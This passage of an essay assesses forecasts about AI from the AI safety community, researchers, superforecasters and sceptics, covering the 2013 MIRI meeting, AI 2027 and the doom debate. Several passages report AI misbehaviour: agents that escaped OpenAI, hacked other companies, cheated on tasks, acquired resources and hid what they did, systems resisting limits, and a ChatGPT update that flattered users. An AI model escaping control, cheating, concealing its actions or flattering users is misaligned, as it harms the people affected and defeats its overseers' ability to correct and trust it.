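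Critics replied that almost any behaviour maximises some score. A robot that does nothing maximises the score "time spent doing nothing", so the theorem alone doesn't show that a capable AI will try to take over the world. Garfinkel found this convincing, though he later said he might drop the example because there was a more favourable way to read Yudkowsky's use of the argument.

Yudkowsky's argument about testing at the 2013 meeting was stronger. MIRI's transcript records him accepting that if something works 1,000 times, the chance that it fails next time is less than 1 in 1,000, provided that the next trial is drawn from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A superintelligent system would be acting in circumstances that no test had covered, so its past good behaviour would give much less reassurance. This argument does not depend on a jump in capability within a week, and it applies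 to systems that learn from data at least as well as to programs written by hand. It shows that safety would be hard to prove, but an unproven system may still be safe.

### The disagreements of 2013

Five people attended the 2013 meeting. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser represented MIRI. The others were Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a researcher in biophysics who now runs the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements. It records both sides' answers to the same questions on the same day, which is rare in the early records of this community. The last column is a judgment made in hindsight.

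| Question | Yudkowsky | His critics | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a safe AI need explicit reasoning and a readable goal? | Yes | Steinhardt: logical methods are unlikely to scale up | Leading systems learn from data, and their safety is unsettled |
| Is a machine that answers questions on any subject feasible? | Really hard | Steinhardt, Amodei: relatively plausible | Critics right |
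| Can people see what is happening inside it? | Opaque at first, partly clear later | Steinhardt, Amodei: not too hard | Yudkowsky right |
| Might an AI maximise smiling faces instead of happiness? | Yes, and this kind of failure is worrying | Steinhardt, Amodei: implausible | Milder versions have occurred |
| Can the hardest safety problems wait for better AI tools? | Time may run out | Karnofsky: often better solved later | Open |

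A milder version of the smiling-faces problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. The company partly blamed training that had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Flattering users is very different from covering the universe with smiling faces, but in both cases the measure used in training no longer matched what the designers wanted.

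Yudkowsky foresaw what would go wrong with capable systems better than his critics did, but he was worse at foreseeing how people would build them. Amodei also guessed that Google would build a general visual system comparable to human vision within 10 or 20 years, which was a better guide to where the technology was going than anything in the basement scenario.

### Who is doing the grading?

Garfinkel called his own examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would give a better impression. He gave about a 50% chance that he would have to correct something in the post. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and used the examples that came to mind first. His post shows that Yudkowsky made several bold and wrong forecasts, but it can't show what share of his forecasts were wrong.

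On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That is reasonable for the nanotechnology forecast, but it does not cover his claims from 2005 and 2008. Garfinkel also gives the early forecast more weight than he would give a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky had built an organisation around it.

In the discussion under the post, another AI safety researcher objected that original thinkers always have a mixed record, and that cautious people escape criticism by never saying anything important. He advised readers to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously but discount his confidence. Garfinkel replied that being unusually original does not make someone's probabilities unusually reliable. The two positions are close. Someone choosing a research topic mostly needs good ideas, but someone dividing a budget also needs the probabilities.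 If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, compared with half of all futures if the chance is 50%.

In August 2026 Muehlhauser asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess how well four early documents had held up. He summarised its verdict on a 2006 paper by Yudkowsky and on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as mostly right about the general nature of the problem but mostly wrong about the technology. Claude found that some of the drives Omohundro described in his paper had now appeared, though in systems unlike those he expected. It judged Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient person at a 2013 meeting.

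These verdicts agree with the record above, but they are weak as independent evidence. Muehlhauser had not vetted them. He chose the documents and had taken part in one of them, as had Amodei, whose company makes Claude. The model also had information about how things had turned out and had probably been trained on a great deal of writing by the same community.

### Why Matthews changed his mind

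After attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, Matthews wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. In April 2026 he called that view extremely obviously wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for it. He had also distrusted any argument that required many imaginative leaps. Matthews now concludes that these institutions were worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had thought.

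His retraction is honest and specific, and he doesn't say the community was right about everything. But he now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds a lot of AI safety work. The people he remembers from the conference include Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shaped Claude's personality. He admits he has forgotten others, who may have been less successful.

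His old rule, that a real danger would have alarmed the mainstream, was right about mobile phones and peak oil but failed badly on AI, which is a reason to treat it as one clue among several. His new rule, to trust this community much more, also needs a limit. The successes that persuaded him concern how fast and how far AI would advance, and they don't show that the community's members know how likely extinction is.

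### Is the community too closed?

Some critics think that agreement within the AI safety community has been mistaken for evidence. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another, so that the same network recruits people, sets the questions and judges the answers. That year, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of human-level AI back through the Extropians and other transhumanists to early twentieth-century eugenics. They recommended building narrower systems with defined purposes that people can test properly.

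The history of an idea cannot show whether it is true, and Good and Wiener had stated the basic worry before there were any Extropians. The charge of insularity matters more when counting how many experts agree, because two researchers who learned the argument on the same website and work for organisations with the same donor did not form their opinions fully independently. Many of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had ties to effective altruism, so their estimates probably weren't fully independent either.

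Members of the community disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports that its interviews found more opposition than the interviewer expected to the traditional view that AI takeover is the main threat, and a field more split than outsiders might infer. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a recent debate in which some of the Extropians' heirs argued that failing to build advanced AI was the greater danger to humanity. Such disagreements make the community look less like an echo chamber, though people who disagree about a great deal can still share the assumptions they first learned.

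### Did they build what they feared?

A more damaging criticism is that the forecasters helped their forecast come true. Henryaj's blog post *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* gives several examples. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both early effective altruists, helped invent a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. They intended it to make AI safer, but it also turned language models into products that ordinary people could use. Members of the same circle worked out early that language models improve predictably with scale, which made it much less risky for companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for a single language model while many colleagues doubted it would work. He then left to found Anthropic, which also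 builds some of the most capable models.

henryaj contrasts them with the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard urged other scientists to keep the idea quiet, and pressed the American government to build the weapon only when he believed that Germany was doing so.

Nobody knows what would have happened without the AI safety community, as henryaj concedes. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and Google had the money to develop it. Even so, the community probably hastened the technology somewhat. That lowers the credit its members deserve for foreseeing the technology's importance, because a prediction shows less foresight when the people who made it helped it come true.

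The same objection has less force against the forecast that AI systems would resist limits. MIRI and others spent years trying to prevent that behaviour, and companies had strong commercial reasons to want obedient products. The behaviour appeared anyway, in systems very different from the ones Omohundro had in mind.

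## Who forecast the pace of AI progress best?

The early AI safety community expected AI to advance quickly, but its members seldom said how far it would get by a given year. Since 2025, superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and members of the public have forecast the same outcomes for specific dates, so their records can be compared.

### Todd's scores

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well. Superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress more than experts did in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

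The table shows the main figures. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems. Task length is how long a skilled person needs to finish software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Annualised revenue is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

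| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
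| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two sets of problems were too low, but higher than most other people's. Experts also underestimated AI progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they expected AI to score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

Todd has a stake in the result. He argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, he writes a newsletter on the subject, and he made some of the forecasts he scored. He also chose which forecasts to include. But he reports his own misses, including some bad ones, and most of the outcomes are public numbers that anyone can check.

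The period Todd chose for his ranking is a bigger problem, because unusually fast progress over those eighteen months makes the most bullish forecasters look best. The ranking shows who was right about that period, but it is weaker evidence of who will notice when progress slows.

### The mathematics problem due in 2054

AI researchers' worst forecast was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

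On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's Claude models (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). The researchers' forecast was off by about 28 years. AI had also helped resolve a second, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the results that made 2026 the year mathematics changed.

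The year 2054 depends partly on how analysts process the answers. Respondents to these surveys give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts then fit a curve to each person's pairs and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgment calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* But it seems very unlikely that any reasonable choice would have moved the date to 2026.

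Other groups' forecasts were closer, but still far off. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel to ask AI experts and superforecasters the same questions over several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at 30%.

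The experts' 60% forecast earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but this makes them look more accurate than they were, because the question gave AI until 2040 and it succeeded in 2026. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which scores a much worse 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecast. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, but the question required the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof would not qualify because a human guided the work.

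Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but this is only one bold forecast.

Researchers did better in 2016, when 352 of them forecast dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed those forecasts after ChatGPT appeared and judged them "just right" overall. Researchers' later answers were unstable. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. One year of new evidence is unlikely to justify a 13-year shift, so the 2022 answer was probably mostly a guess.

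Some sceptics had at least said what would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and other computer scientists said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematics problems, perhaps even Millennium problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson has changed his view. He is scathing about people who keep replacing each test with a harder one as soon as AI passes it.

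### Kokotajlo's essay of 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story. He had not yet worked at an AI company. Clara Collier went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

In "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and that several copies would then work together and check each other's output. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and they are now known as agents. He foresaw training runs costing over $100 million and enough revenue to cover them in 2023. He also foresaw an American fight with China over chips, but he dated it to 2024 and it began in 2022. He wrote that AI would not have raised economic growth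 by 2026.

His method was to ask what the obvious next step would be, write it down, and start again from there. He told Collier that he had been lucky to get the exact years right.

He also made substantial errors. He expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives, but it did not come. He expected the chip shortage to ease, but it got worse, and new chip factories took longer than he thought. He expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. He thought assistants would play video games with their users, and had not worked out how much computation a model needs to process the images.

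Kokotajlo was assessing his own forecasts, though Collier pressed him on the failures. His forecasts were most accurate about what developers would build next and much less accurate about politics and factories. Earlier futurists had a similar record.

### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that take over coding and then AI research, with superintelligence arriving before the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, so they expected events to happen later than in the scenario more often than earlier.

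*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%, the range Todd cites. At that speed, events that take a year in the story would take 13 to 17 months.

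The percentage depends on how the graders average. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. An error in the forecasters' published graph also affected one comparison. The length of coding tasks was growing at 0.66 times the speed shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the speed their model implied.

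OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the story. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best model scored 74.5% by the middle of 2025, compared with 85% in the story.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) concluded from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. That is five months ahead of the story. The most aggressive version of the group's August model had given this less than a 4% chance. In February the same group had placed AI's contribution to research behind schedule, so either it grew very fast or it is very hard to measure, and probably both.

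### A crowd that got 2025 nearly right

An online survey is an exception to Todd's conclusion that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers with the survey's organisers and Kokotajlo's group. Most respondents were fairly junior and had some experience in AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. The survey is about the closest thing to a poll of the wider AI safety community.

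| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

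The median forecaster was almost exactly right about FrontierMath a year ahead. Todd, writing in August 2025, predicted a lower score for a date a year later. The crowd still missed revenue by half and expected the public to worry much more than it did. It also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which OpenAI did.

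People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly worse at forecasting the next twelve months than people who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance. This counts against the idea that believing in a coming upheaval improved people's forecasts.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd gives two technical reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. He often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is sensible when both are plausible, but the faster trend continued.

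He had also misread the scale. When something grows by a steady factor, equal steps are multiplications. A benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, so the next step of the same size from 10% takes it to 20%, and Todd had been thinking of something more like 12%. (The rule has to fail near the top, since no score can pass 100%.)

Revenue has no ceiling, so it shows both errors clearly. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2024. A year later they and the much smaller xAI had $30.4 billion, or 4.75 times as much. If revenue grows by a factor of $g$ each year, then $t$ years after the end of 2025 it will be

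$$R(t) = 30.4 \times g^{\,t} \text{ billion dollars}$$

At the end of July 2026, $t$ is 7/12. Many respondents to the 2025 survey assumed growth of two to three times a year, so 2.5 can represent the slower trend.

| Assumption | Forecast for the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Same number of dollars added as in 2025 ($24 billion a year) | $44 billion |
| Growth falls back to 2.5 times a year | $52 billion |
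| Growth halfway between the two trends (3.4 times a year) | $63 billion |
| Growth stays at 4.75 times a year | $75 billion |
| Actual, OpenAI and Anthropic alone | About $100 billion |

Someone who extrapolated the dollars added, rather than the growth rate, would have forecast less than half the real figure. Even a forecast that avoided both of Todd's mistakes would have been too low, because growth sped up to nearly eightfold a year. Todd concedes that he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

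Small changes in an assumed growth rate compound over time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of about 4.5 under the old estimate and 8 under the new one.

The best-known forecast thrown off by compounding is "biological anchors", a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, using comparisons such as the computing a brain does over a lifetime, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her answer was around 2050, which now looks much too late. Her figure for how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed was too low. If algorithms double in efficiency every three years, a decade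 of progress cuts the computing needed by a factor of about 10, but if they double every year, it cuts it by a factor of about 1,000.

Readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, have argued about why Cotra's forecast was wrong. One critic suspected that social pressure had determined the date, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other number to keep it respectable. The critic noted that her later revisions moved in the same direction as general opinion. Alexander replied that she had used the only existing study of algorithmic progress, and that even rounding its figure up would have given a date far too late. Alexander helped write "AI 2027" and has a stake in the subject, but his point about the single study is easy to check and seems to explain most of the error.

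Cotra later became one of the better forecasters, placing third out of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. In August 2026 she scored ten predictions she had made in January, and her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), reports that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

### Jobs, growth and weddings

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026, and he says there has been none. They were right, but the forecast was easy, since it only required things to stay as they were. Forecasts that large effects will follow are harder, and no outcome yet counts for or against them.

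Cotra gave a 20% chance that an AI agent would organise a typical wedding for 100 guests in 2026, from choosing a venue to seating the guests. By August no agent had come close, although AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad. Unlike an olympiad problem, a wedding has no answer to check, and organising one depends on other people, such as caterers, returning calls.

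Company leaders have been the least reliable forecasters on this side. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as failures. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected agents to join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by then, and Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than any human. The fourth was by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who thought radiologists would soon be obsolete. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be the worst, and gives no credit to those that come true a year late. Todd's more generous reading of the leaders may be fair on capabilities, but a hospital deciding in 2016 how many radiologists to train needed the date to be right.

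### Outsiders, insiders or a ruler

The company leaders' forecasts of how capable AI would become were the closest, but they had advantages that outsiders lacked. They knew what their laboratories were about to release, and they decided how much to spend on the next model, so their forecasts were partly plans. They also gain from sounding bold, which is a reason to discount what they say about effects outside their own companies.

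Kokotajlo's essay is the best evidence for the outsiders. He had no inside information in 2021 and forecast better than the researchers who answered surveys in the following years. But he is one person, and he is well known partly because he was right. The 421 forecasters are a fairer sample, and they predicted benchmark results well regardless of what they believed about the longer run.

The better forecasters were willing to extend existing trends. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) credits such people with predicting that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI agents were statistically level with skilled humans on one benchmark. De Neufville had written a year earlier that they could not compete. A simple rule of this kind, which requires neither credentials nor distrust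 of experts, also beat Tetlock's experts and the participants in the 2022 tournament.

A forecaster applying the rule still has to choose which line to extend. Forecasters who extended the steep part of the SWE-bench curve overshot, and the peak-oil bloggers had also extended a curve. Kokotajlo told Collier that several lines usually fit the past and a forecaster has to argue for one of them.

The trends that matter most may also be getting harder for outsiders to see. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Only a few people can check the numbers she starts from. She works at METR but did not see its full report, and Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

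## How much weight do today's dissenting voices on AI deserve?

Someone who warned in 2014 that AI might kill everyone was an outsider, but in 2026 that person may run a research team at a leading AI company. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists, signed a statement calling the risk of extinction a global priority, as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem*.

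Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has not shared in the new wealth. In its first fundraiser for six years, it sought $6 million and received just over $1.8 million from supporters. MIRI wants to halt the work that many other people in AI safety now earn a living from, and some of those people once admired it. According to Transformer's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Dario Amodei was an early follower of the movement that Yudkowsky helped to start, and Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first major backer.

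Most of today's other well-known dissenters have credentials. Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Emily Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Both work outside the AI companies. Ed Zitron is the most like the housing bloggers, because he has no post in AI or finance. He runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter that calls AI a financial bubble.

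### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Bensinger and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument. They see no reason for AI to stop at human level, and note that programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best in a single year. They expect systems that can carry out long, difficult projects to behave as if they have goals, but developers can't write those goals down. Developers instead adjust a system until its behaviour looks right, so it may end up pursuing something other than what they wanted.

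The book compares this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, only for people to invent sweeteners that contain no energy. A system far more capable than people, with goals that don't include their welfare, would have little reason to spare the land and power they depend on. Bensinger and colleagues conclude that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

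A critic can accept that training is imprecise and still doubt that a small error would be fatal, since people with imperfect values already share the world. MIRI answers that people share it because they are roughly equal in power, and a superintelligence would have no equals. Whether a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster is probably the most important disagreement in the debate, and no experiment has settled it.

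Soares said in October 2026 that humanity probably has less than a decade left, and that he has not paid into his retirement account for about ten years (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He compared himself to someone predicting that the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game, without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate. The comparison explains how a person can be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will happen. But Carlsen has a long record of wins, while nobody has observed a superintelligence. The comparison also assumes that AI will be an opponent.

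Sympathetic readers have found weaknesses too. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the book shifts between claiming that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's and claiming that everyone dies if anyone builds it at all. If only today's techniques are deadly, better ones might solve the problem. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, roughly the first two-thirds of the book retell a story that Yudkowsky and others told mostly between 2005 and 2008, long before modern language models. Kraus (2025) titled his review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

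In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first year with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They describe agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. About 700 attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many tried to hide what they had done.

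These events support the claim that capable systems will break rules to get things done. They fit less well with the idea that humanity gets only one try, because the agents did no known lasting harm and investigators could study what went wrong. Soares told the podcast that the incident gave him hope for a similar reason, since it demonstrated part of his argument to the public while doing little harm.

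### What would count against the case for stopping

Mechanize, a company that builds tools for automating work, complained that its critics offer no standard argument to answer, and it treated the book as the closest thing to one. A LessWrong user reposted its essay as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. The company has an obvious interest in the debate, but the complaint that the prediction of doom is unfalsifiable is serious. Critics can treat an AI's misbehavior as confirming the danger and explain good behavior by saying the AI may only be waiting.

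Valentine's LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) proposed that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt basically like June 2025. He suspected that the talk of danger might keep seeming to rise without leading to anything. Setting a test in advance was a good idea, but by the end of 2026 this one looked unlikely to count against the pessimists, because AI had already changed too much.

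A better test is whether serious misbehaviour becomes rarer as systems with real opportunities to do harm become more capable. Several years of such a decline would count strongly against the claim that training produces dangerous goals by default. Yudkowsky could still reasonably argue that superintelligence would be a new situation, but his certainty would be much less justified.

The group's demands also need more evidence than its warnings do. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the institute has worked since 2024 to persuade policymakers and the public that a global halt is needed. PauseAI, a campaign group that organises protests, wants an international pause. Soares said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. A 10% chance of extinction would easily justify preparing ways to stop AI development,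 such as tracking advanced chips. Bombing an ally requires confidence that the danger is real and close, and that bombing would reduce it.

LessWrong itself stays out of the campaign. The description of Doom Debates' *Are We A Circular Firing Squad?* (2025), a podcast with the director of PauseAI US, criticizes the site's leaders for regarding efforts to rally support behind important claims as "political fighting". Staying out frustrates campaigners, but it probably helps the site keep publishing critics like Valentine.

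### An ordinary technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world as electricity did, greatly but over decades. They treat inventing a method, building useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. Electric motors did little for factory output for about forty years, until owners rebuilt their factories around them. Laws, habits and the need for reliability slow the adoption of even clever inventions.

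They also doubt that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. They are concerned with how much power people give AI systems, and they would limit it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and giving each system only the permissions it needs.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The best support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is an October study, reported by Ars Technica and listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). It found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of delay. The lack of any large effect on employment or growth also fits their view.

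The escapes from OpenAI fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument badly. The company had strong reasons to use audits and limited permissions, and its agents still got out. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the company applied these methods carelessly, which may be true, but competing companies will often be careless.

Their argument is also weakest inside the AI companies themselves. A hospital may take years to adopt a new tool, but an AI developer can use its own model the day it is ready. In November 2026, *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted a change to the papers Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, in which the company warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies list many unlikely risks in such papers, but they can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so the warning deserves more attention than a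 remark in an interview.

Unlike most people in this debate, Narayanan and Kapoor named tasks where they expected AI to stay near human level. One was forecasting political events such as elections, where they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams. By July 2026, AI agents had matched skilled human forecasters on one benchmark. If agents beat the best human teams by a wide margin, that will count against their claim that many tasks have a ceiling just above human ability. Their claim that adoption will be slow is better supported, and only a lasting jump in productivity across many industries would count against it.

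### Present harms

Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru think that talk of extinction draws attention away from what AI companies are already doing. Their evidence on present harms is strong. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, and anyone with the photographs could repeat the test. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

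In 2021 Bender, Gebru and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together according to probability without any grasp of meaning. Whether a model understands anything is partly a philosophical question, and better models may never settle it. Many readers also concluded that such systems could not do demanding intellectual work, and that was wrong. In 2025 an AI system from Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

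In the Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate about doom by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding. On this view, warning about the danger is a way of boasting. Ball quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and says the real objection is to the framing, not the probabilities.

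Ball is right that journalists too easily assume that the people who make a technology know where it will lead. His argument is weaker as a history of the idea. He mentions Bostrom's 2014 book himself, and Wiener's warning dates from 1960, when there was no AI industry to profit from it. Companies may well find the story useful now. That would be a reason to distrust their motives, but it doesn't change the probabilities, which somebody still has to estimate.

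The claim that talk of doom distracts people from AI's present harms is testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 paper by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Politicians and funders, who have limited time and money, might behave differently. If money and laws devoted to present harms keep growing while fear of extinction spreads, that will count against the group's claim about distraction, but not against Gebru's findings about biased software.

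### Is AI a financial bubble?

Zitron argues that AI companies spend far more than they earn and survive only as long as investors keep funding them. When the money stops, he expects them to fail and drag down other technology firms. In *AI Bubble 2027*, published in August 2025, Zitron (2025) listed the events he expected to mark the end. Growth would slow at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI. Funding would dry up, OpenAI or Anthropic would collapse, and at least one of the largest technology companies would stop its heavy spending. He gave no strict timeline but wrote about the following 18 months and cited an investor's estimate that pointed to February 2027.

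Dan Luu, who had graded the futurists harshly, assessed the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions that favoured neither right nor wrong ones, and read the posts they came from. He scored only predictions that had come due, and concluded that Zitron was wrong about nearly everything. The table shows three of Luu's examples and one from The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026).

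| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
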